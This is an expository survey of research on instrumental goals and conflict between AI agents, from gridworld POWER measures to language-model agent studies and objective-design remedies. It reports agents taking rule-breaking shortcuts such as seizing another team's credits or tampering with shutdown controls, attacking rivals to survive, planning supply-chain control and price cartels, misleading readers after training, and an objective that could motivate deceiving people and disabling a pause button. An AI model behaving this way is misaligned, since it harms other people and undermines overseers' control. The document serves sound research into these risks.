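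An agent with a faulty reward could behave exactly like one that had the correct reward but had generalised badly. Both would keep tagging when apples were plentiful. More varied training could help the agent that had generalised badly, but it would only teach the one with the faulty reward to tag more reliably. In the original Gathering experiments, researchers can rule out a faulty reward by reading the rules. When the reward function is itself a trained network, they have to test it too, for example by checking whether it still gives a high score to states where the rival is absent and no apples are left.

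## Language-model agents given separate goals

An agent in Gathering starts with no knowledge and learns only from the rewards it gets for apples. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model reads instructions, uses software tools and decides what to do next. The model has already learned a great deal before anyone gives it a task. The agent's goal usually comes from a prompt, the text that tells it what to do, but developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model further to earn a particular reward. If a prompt causes conflict, anyone can rewrite it, but a habit from training may show up under many other prompts.

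Many language-model agents will work for different people in the same places. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of agents that compete for appointment slots on behalf of their users. Such goals are *rivalrous*, meaning that the agents have separate tasks that need the same limited resource. Goals are *opposed* if one agent can succeed only when another fails, as in an election. Nearly all the experiments with several language models use rivalrous or opposed goals, so they are more like the apple games than the gridworlds.

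### Shortcuts taken by a single agent

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often an agent working alone takes a useful shortcut, usually against the rules. Each of its seven office and computing tasks has an official procedure and a way around it. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can reduce the team's usage or request an extension, but it can also take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In others, it can submit a job under someone else's account or tamper with the controls that are about to shut down its machine.

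Ten models did each task three times under eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. Software checked the files and accounts, so the result did not depend on the agent's explanation. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

The conditions greatly affected the results. Each row below covers 210 runs, and most of the counts are calculated from differences the paper reports.

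| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Forbidden, success described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, success critical, "existential" framing added | 3 |
| Rule stated vaguely | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

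Making the shortcut useless, with permission unchanged, reduced its use from 17 runs to 1. None of those 18 runs broke a rule. This comparison works much like the guaranteed-outcome test and is good evidence that the agents took the shortcut because it helped. Describing the task as critical had no effect, but blocking the official route raised the count from 4 to 37.

Most agents that took the shortcut had tried the official route first. When the official route left one team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. The agents seem to have taken shortcuts to finish a job, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder to report obstacles reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

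The benchmark contains no tasks with several agents. The team that loses its credits cannot object or take them back, so the results don't show how a conflict would develop. They do suggest that one might start when a shortage blocks the official route for many agents at once, because agents took the most shortcuts when that route was blocked.

Yufei He and colleagues (2025) ask in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that tests of this kind measure such behaviour more directly than earlier ones, but often cover only one family of behaviour or put special pressure on the model. Comparing finished models is also a weak way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they usually differ in size and data too. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement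 learning is better. A difference between models tested alone would not show that two of them would come into conflict.

### Survival without an assigned goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) based their experiments in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Each agent loses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It can share energy with a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

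In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. GPT-4.1, two smaller OpenAI models and two Claude models never attacked, so capability alone doesn't explain the attacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

These percentages come from very few trials. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so 83% means five out of six. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in only one of six. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. But a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve if the sentence had no effect. If the effect is real, it could also mean that GPT-4o was following the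 usual plot of such stories.

Survival was not clearly an instrumental goal here, because the agents had no other goal for it to serve. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents the goal of fetching treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied despite the poison. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, an agent that abandons its task to stay alive is not surviving in order to complete the task.

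*The Energy Society* (2026) ties survival to the cost of running a model, so an agent that uses up its budget of generated text stops operating. When agents competed, they sometimes used recommendations to benefit themselves.

### Separate tasks and rival businesses

A shared computing service is closer to how people already use these agents. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave several agents jobs to run and a limited supply of cheap computing time. Agents could pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue. Two agents could repeatedly put each other first, which delayed the rest and left some jobs unfinished. Nobody had told them to do this, and instructions to behave fairly often failed to prevent such behaviour while the agents still benefited from it. The agents' goals competed from the start because every job needed the same cheap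 computing time.

In other experiments, the prompt itself gives the agents opposing goals. The AI testing company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year. Each model's task is to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A summary page titled *Andon Labs* quotes one version of the prompt, which threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. A model given such instructions can be expected to try to beat its rivals, so the methods it chooses are more informative than the fact that it competes.

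Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which the model Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This would have let Fable 5 dictate the competitor's prices, which makes it similar to blocking the corridor in the gridworld maze.

Models behave differently in the same contest, so the prompt does not fully explain their behavior. When Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes fewer price cartels with Opus 4.8 than with earlier models, and worse business results. These differences presumably come from how Anthropic and OpenAI trained the models, but the contests don't show which part of the training was responsible.

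Rivals can also share instrumental goals, as they do in a cartel. High prices help every seller earn more, even if each wants to come first. But a seller that cares about its rank has good reason to break the agreement once the others have raised their prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

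### Different goals made opposed by the rules

Two agents with different goals can still be opponents if only one of them can win. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each player a different secret objective, and only the first to reach its objective won. Players could make private deals and break them. Over more than 1,100 games, language-model agents were more reliable partners than human players and accepted deals without a counteroffer more often (67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3%). Prompting the agents to negotiate differently raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7% without further training.

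*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a similar design. One team of three agents needs wood to build a shelter, and another needs stone and gems to build a market. The teams have no reason to fight over materials, but an overseer eliminates one agent every ten turns according to rank, and agents can attack and steal. Any violence could be due to the eliminations, so removing the overseer would give a much better test of whether unrelated goals lead to conflict.

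### When helping another agent costs something

Conflict can also take the milder form of neglect, as it did in the landmark room. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied agents that could either answer a question of their own for a reward of 0.35 or pay a cost k to uncover a hidden danger for another agent. In one version, a scripted partner always made good use of the help, and the helper received a share s of the team's reward. With the paper's numbers, helping pays better for the helper only if

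s > 0.35 + k

The team gains from the help even when s is lower. At a cost of 0.10, for example, an agent with a share of 0.40 would lose 0.05 by helping.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It always helped when its share was just above the threshold and never when it was just below. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping was against its own interest, and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly. All of them received the same kind of instructions, so a model's earlier training strongly affects how it treats a private reward.

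In the full game, where its partner was another model, Fable 5 paid to uncover the danger in 55.6% of cases when this cost nothing extra, but in only 5.6% when the cost was 0.15. It is therefore too early to call Fable 5 altruistic, and a model's willingness to help in one setting may not reliably predict what it does in another.

Agents can also harm each other through misunderstanding. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models from different companies interpreted the same public announcements differently, and some consistently earned more than others as a result. The difference appeared immediately and lasted over ten rounds.

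### Training a model to win an audience

The models in these prompt-based experiments received no extra training for their games. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, and told them to stay truthful. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

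The table shows how often a separate model, GPT-4o, detected each problem before and after training with the readers' comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in election statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
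| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Across both training methods, the problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures came from different training methods.

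Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, yet readers preferred its pitches to the untrained model's only 50.5% of the time. Llama's posts won 52.4% of the time while containing less disinformation than before. Some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. A comparison with a model trained on versions picked at random would help test this, since that model would have the same amount of training but no pressure to win.

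The two versions had opposed goals, since only one could win, but the same model wrote both and no second model was learning. The experiment is therefore about training a model to please an audience. A company with no competitors might get the same result by rewarding a model for persuading customers. The readers lose, and their position is similar to that of the bystander in Disempower-Grid.

### Training models against each other

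In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the agents on both sides by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. They used models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

One of their games comes fairly close to giving the agents unrelated goals. In each round, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each agent values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 apiece. The values are random, except that the agents must disagree about at least one kind and must value the whole collection equally. Both agents then say how many of each they want. If they ask for more than there is, they share the items in proportion to their requests.

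When two agents value items differently, both can do well if each takes what it values more. However, an item that an agent hardly wants is still worth 1 point to it, and it loses nothing by asking. Suppose there are ten hats, each worth 10 points to you and 1 point to me. If we both ask for all ten, we get five each. Compared with you getting all ten, I gain 5 points and you lose 50.

The table compares two simple strategies. An agent that divides by value asks for every item it values more than the other agent does, none that the other values more, and half of the rest. The figures are this agent's average payoff per round.

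| | Other agent divides by value | Other agent asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by value | 127.5 | 68.3 |
| Asks for everything | 141.7 | 82.5 |

An agent does better by asking for everything, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each gets 45 points less than it could have had. The trained models learned to ask for everything, bidding as high as possible even for items they valued less. All three model families ended up playing greedily in this game and in two others.

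In another experiment, the agents exchanged messages before dividing a pile of coins. Agents trained on their own payoffs earned 27.5 per round against each other, while agents trained on the sum of both payoffs earned 49.9. The game and the learning method were the same, so the difference in reward caused the gap. This is much stronger evidence that training produced the conflict than any comparison between finished models would be.

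The researchers also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which did not learn. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. The value of the coins depended on rock, paper, scissors, and the small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning effort, accepted the claim. As in the gridworld experiments, the learner gained from facing an opponent that could not adapt, but here the two were competing for the same coins.

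Unlike the language models that wrote programs for Gathering that included shooting, the agents that Piche and colleagues trained had a clear incentive to be greedy, and they learned to be greedy during training.

### Measuring whether the agents' interests are opposed

No published study appears to have measured the POWER correlation (α) or anything equivalent between language-model agents with separate goals. The existing studies measure payoffs or count actions. *Human Values Matter* (2026), for example, labels an action as power-seeking if it mainly aims to gain more control or resources than the agent needs for short-term survival. This label describes what an agent did, but not whether the situations that help one agent tend to harm another.

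The nearest existing tool is EELMA, which *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses to estimate empowerment. Researchers could try applying it to two agents in the same environment.

A more direct test would start two agents in a shared workspace from many situations, with different numbers of computing credits or different files locked. For each situation, the researcher would draw many pairs of unrelated tasks and record each agent's average success. The correlation between the two averages across situations would be roughly equivalent to α. Running each agent alone from the same situations would show how much of any loss was due to the other agent.

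*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a setup that could be adapted to test for conflict. Four agents work on separate tasks and share one data store, and nobody tells them that the others exist. Two of the tasks depend on each other because the study is about coordination. A test of conflict would replace those two with independent tasks and limit the store's capacity.

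The correlation would depend heavily on which situations the researcher included. If the situations differed mainly in the total number of credits, both agents would do well in the same ones, and the correlation would be positive. If the total stayed fixed and only its division between the agents changed, the correlation would probably be negative. The gridworld experiments avoided this choice because they covered every joint state of a small board, but nobody can list every state of a real computer system.

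## Changing the agents' objectives to reduce the conflict

The most direct remedy is to make the agents' goals agree. On the three-by-three board, identical goals gave a POWER correlation (α) of 1 and independent goals gave about −0.5. Harris and simonsdsuo also tested intermediate cases to find how much agreement would stop the agents from valuing opposite states.

### Sharing a goal some of the time

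They mixed the two extremes. In each draw, both agents received the same reward function with probability β, and otherwise they received independent ones. The reward correlation is then also β. Because POWER is an average over draws, the POWER of each joint state is a weighted average of its two extreme values:

POWER_β(s) = β · POWER_same(s) + (1 − β) · POWER_independent(s)

A state with a POWER of 0.9 under identical goals and 0.6 under independent ones would therefore have a POWER of 0.66 at β = 0.2. Unlike POWER, the correlation α is not linear in β. It reached zero at a β of about 0.2, while a straight line from −0.5 to 1 would reach zero at one third.

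A game with a single move helps to explain why a little agreement has a large effect. H has two options, A has either one or two, and every outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1. As on the board, H chooses as if A moved at random, and A then picks its best reply. H's average reward is as follows.

| | A has one move | A has two moves | Effect on H of A's second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent goals | 0.667 | 0.617 | −0.050 |
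| Identical goals | 0.667 | 0.783 | +0.117 |

A's second move helps H more when their goals are identical than it hurts H when their goals are independent. The two effects cancel when β is 0.3, so the move hurts H below that value and helps H above it. A gains from the move in either case.

This small game has a different threshold from the board, so 0.2 does not apply in general. The threshold also depends on how the rewards are drawn. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, α would be zero even without any agreement.

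How the goals are mixed also matters, because very different pairs of goals can have the same correlation. Suppose A can bring about any of a huge number of states, whose rewards to H are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward correlation is 0.875 in every row of this table.

| How A's rewards relate to H's | H's average reward when A gets its favourite state |
|---|---|
| Identical in 87.5% of draws, independent in the rest | 0.94 |
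| Identical for H's worse half of the states, shuffled within the better half | 0.75 |
| Identical for H's better half of the states, shuffled within the worse half | 1.00 |

An α of zero is also limited reassurance to someone who builds one AI system. Good draws offset bad ones only in the average, and that person gets one draw. At β = 0.2, A still has a completely unrelated goal in four draws out of five, and H is as badly off in those draws as it was before.

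To use this remedy, a designer must know what the human wants and give the AI system the same goal. Both are hard, and an agent trained on the right reward may still learn a different goal, as the agent that hoarded keys did.

### Limiting the damage another agent can do

If designers can't make the goals agree, they can try to make each agent less exposed to the others. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Michelle Li and Michael Dennis train agents to avoid situations in which another agent could do them a lot of harm. Their measure of "power" is not the same as POWER. The power of agent j over agent i in a given state is

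(i's expected return if everyone follows their policies) − (i's expected return if j takes the worst action for i once, then goes back to its policy)

where "return" means total future reward. Each agent then maximises its task return minus λ times the power that others have over it, added up over all time steps. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for safety.

In their simplest example, a risky move pays a player 3, or nothing if the other player attacks, and a defensive move always pays 2. The other player's power is 3 after the risky move and 0 after the defensive one. With the penalty, the risky move is worth 3 − 3λ, so the defensive move is better if λ is above one third. A player who expected an attack with probability λ would calculate the same values, so in a one-step game the penalty is equivalent to assuming that the other player sometimes turns hostile.

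The penalty has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, agents would guard against a first betrayal but not a second, and would trust an agent more after it had betrayed them.

Li and Dennis tested two training methods. At each step, the first has probability λ of replacing the other agent's action with the most harmful one available. The second calculates the penalty directly by comparing the other agent's action with the worst one it could have taken. The second method gives a steadier learning signal, but it needs a simulator that can return to the same state and try a different action.

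The main experiment used a cooking game based on Overcooked. One cook could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. The cooks shared a nearby pot, and each had a private pot further away. They could make nine soups if one used the shared pot, but the other could then ruin a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they could make only eight. These are the results for λ = 0.25, averaged over five trials.

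| Training | Task reward | Power over the first cook | Power over the second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Injected sabotage | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Direct penalty | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

The direct penalty more than halved the power over each cook and reduced the reward by about a tenth, roughly from nine soups to eight.

In a more dangerous version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and λ was only 0.0001. The direct method reduced the power over each cook to under 140, from well over 100,000 on average with task reward alone. Injected sabotage did not reduce this power overall, probably because the sabotage happened only once in 10,000 steps.

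The two cooks always received the same reward, so these experiments do not involve unrelated goals. With separate goals, the penalty could easily backfire, because the surest way to reduce another agent's power over you is to disable it. A cook who did that would lose a useful partner, but in Gathering the penalty would give an agent one more reason to shoot its rival.

The measure also misses harm an agent is already doing. Suppose A's policy is to stand at the end of the corridor in the maze and keep H inside. Nothing A could do in a single step would make H much worse off, so A's measured power over H would be close to zero. Li and Dennis list deviations longer than one step as future work. Even with a better measure, the designer would need to know what actions the other agents could take and how they normally behave.

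### Giving the bystander some weight

Power regularisation makes the exposed agent more careful. For an assistant that takes options from a bystander, it seems fairer to change the assistant. Yang and colleagues did this by adding the bystander's total empowerment to the user's. In general, the assistant would maximise

J_U + λJ_B

where J_U and J_B are the two people's total effective empowerment and λ is now the bystander's weight. At λ = 0 the bystander doesn't count, and at λ = 1 the two people count equally.

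The right weight depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose it has three options, with the following totals in bits.

| Assistant's action | User | Bystander | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the user and blocks the hallway | 60 | 20 | **60** | 70 | 80 |
| Frees the user more slowly and leaves the hallway open | 50 | 50 | 50 | **75** | 100 |
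| Spends most of its time helping the bystander | 30 | 75 | 30 | 67.5 | **105** |

The assistant leaves the hallway open if λ is between one third and 0.8. Below that range it blocks the bystander, and above it the assistant is of almost no use to the user. If the assistant could free the user just as well without blocking the hallway, as in the layout where it only had to step aside, any λ above zero would keep the hallway open and the user would lose nothing.

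Yang and colleagues tested equal weights in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less. The bystander did better than the researchers had predicted. They did not test smaller weights, so it is unclear how much of the user's loss was necessary.

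The weight is harder to choose when there are more bystanders. With four bystanders at a weight of 0.5 each, the user accounts for only a third of the total weight. To estimate each bystander's empowerment, the assistant must also know what actions that bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic. The assistant could also satisfy this objective by giving bystanders influence they don't care about, as with the panel of switches.

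### Counting everyone's power

A plain sum also allows the assistant to take a lot from one person if others gain slightly more in total. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an objective that penalises this. Their AI system has no task of its own. It tries to keep people able to reach a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which ones they have.

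For each person h and each possible goal g, the system estimates the probability V_h(g) that the person would reach the goal if they wanted to. It squares these probabilities and adds them up:

X_h = Σ V_h(g)²

X_h is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably achieve. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of two rooms they choose has an X_h of 2. If they had only an even chance of success, X_h would be 0.5. The system then combines everyone's figures into a score for the present moment, which in its simplest form is

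U = −Σ 1/X_h

Finally, it adds up the scores over time, with the usual discounting. The full version also penalises large swings in power from one time to another.

The fraction 1/X_h penalises inequality. When a person goes from two sure options to one, their part of the penalty rises from 0.5 to 1. Another person with two options contributes only 0.5, so giving that person more options, however many, could not make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last binary choice.

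The protection is weaker in a crowd. Suppose that three people have two options each, for a total penalty of 1.5. If the system leaves one person with a single option and gives the other two five options each, the penalty falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the system would prefer to do so. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the general rule. If the penalty is 1/X_h^ξ, gains to k other people with two options each can never outweigh one person's last choice as long as

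k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, the rule protects one person against one other. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and the system would then ignore almost everyone except the people with the least power.

On the three-by-three board, H lost POWER because it could not tell what A would do. Heitzig and Potham's objective also gives their system a reason to make binding promises, because the system assumes that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B done and has two buttons. If the system promises which button leads to which task, a perfectly rational person has an X_h of 2. If it simply does one of the tasks, X_h is 1. If it secretly decides what each button does, the person can only guess, and X_h is 0.5.

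The experimental evidence is slight. In a small gridworld, a locked door kept one simulated person from their goal, and the AI system treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging because moving out of the way is the step that an assistant blocking a hallway fails to take. But the gridworld had only one person in it, so the experiment could not test the penalty for inequality or show what happens to bystanders. The 2026 paper has no experiments. It derives the formulas from axioms, such as that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement.

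The designer no longer needs to know anyone's actual goals, but does need a list of possible goals, a model of the world, and a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. Errors in any of these could make the system rate an action as helpful when it is not. Partly for this reason, the system chooses better-scoring actions more often, but does not always choose the one with the best score.

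Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the objective can lead to unwelcome behaviour even when the models are correct. In one example, two people would normally settle on an arrangement where one is certain to succeed and the other has a one in three chance. If the system makes each of them wrongly expect the other to be uncooperative, both give way, and each then has a three in four chance. This reduces the total penalty from 10 to about 3.6, so the system has a strong reason to deceive them. It would also usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help, and it might disable its pause button if it considered itself useful enough.

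### Managing instrumental goals or eliminating them

A system designed to protect people's power would therefore have an instrumental reason to protect itself, much like Omohundro's chess robot. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that we should expect this, using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what must be the case for a given end to be achieved. Bricks and beams, for example, become necessary only once someone decides to build a house. Similarly, once designers give an AI system an end to pursue over a long period in a particular environment, certain means become necessary whether or not anyone asked for them. Other instrumental behaviour arises by accident, when training, users and surroundings interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Fourie concludes that engineers cannot remove instrumental goals as they would bugs, and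 should instead keep them within acceptable bounds by shaping the system's ends, environment and range of actions.

This is convincing about instrumental goals in general, since any agent that needs several steps to reach its goal will have some, such as fetching a key. It is less convincing about the particular instrumental goals that cause conflict, because a hypothetical necessity lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. If designers supply enough apples for both agents in Gathering, shooting a rival stops being worthwhile, which eliminates the reason to shoot rather than merely managing it. Many harmful means, such as closing the hallway on the bystander, were never necessary in the first place.

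Fourie suggests shortening AI systems' planning horizons so they have less need to acquire resources or preserve themselves. The gridworld results only partly support this. In the maze, only a far-sighted A gained visibly from trapping H, but when the agents could share a cell, a shorter horizon made their preferences more opposed. A shorter horizon removes conflicts in which an agent accepts a loss now for a gain later, but it does not help when one agent's freedom makes the other's next step less predictable. It would also make the system worse at long tasks people want it to do.
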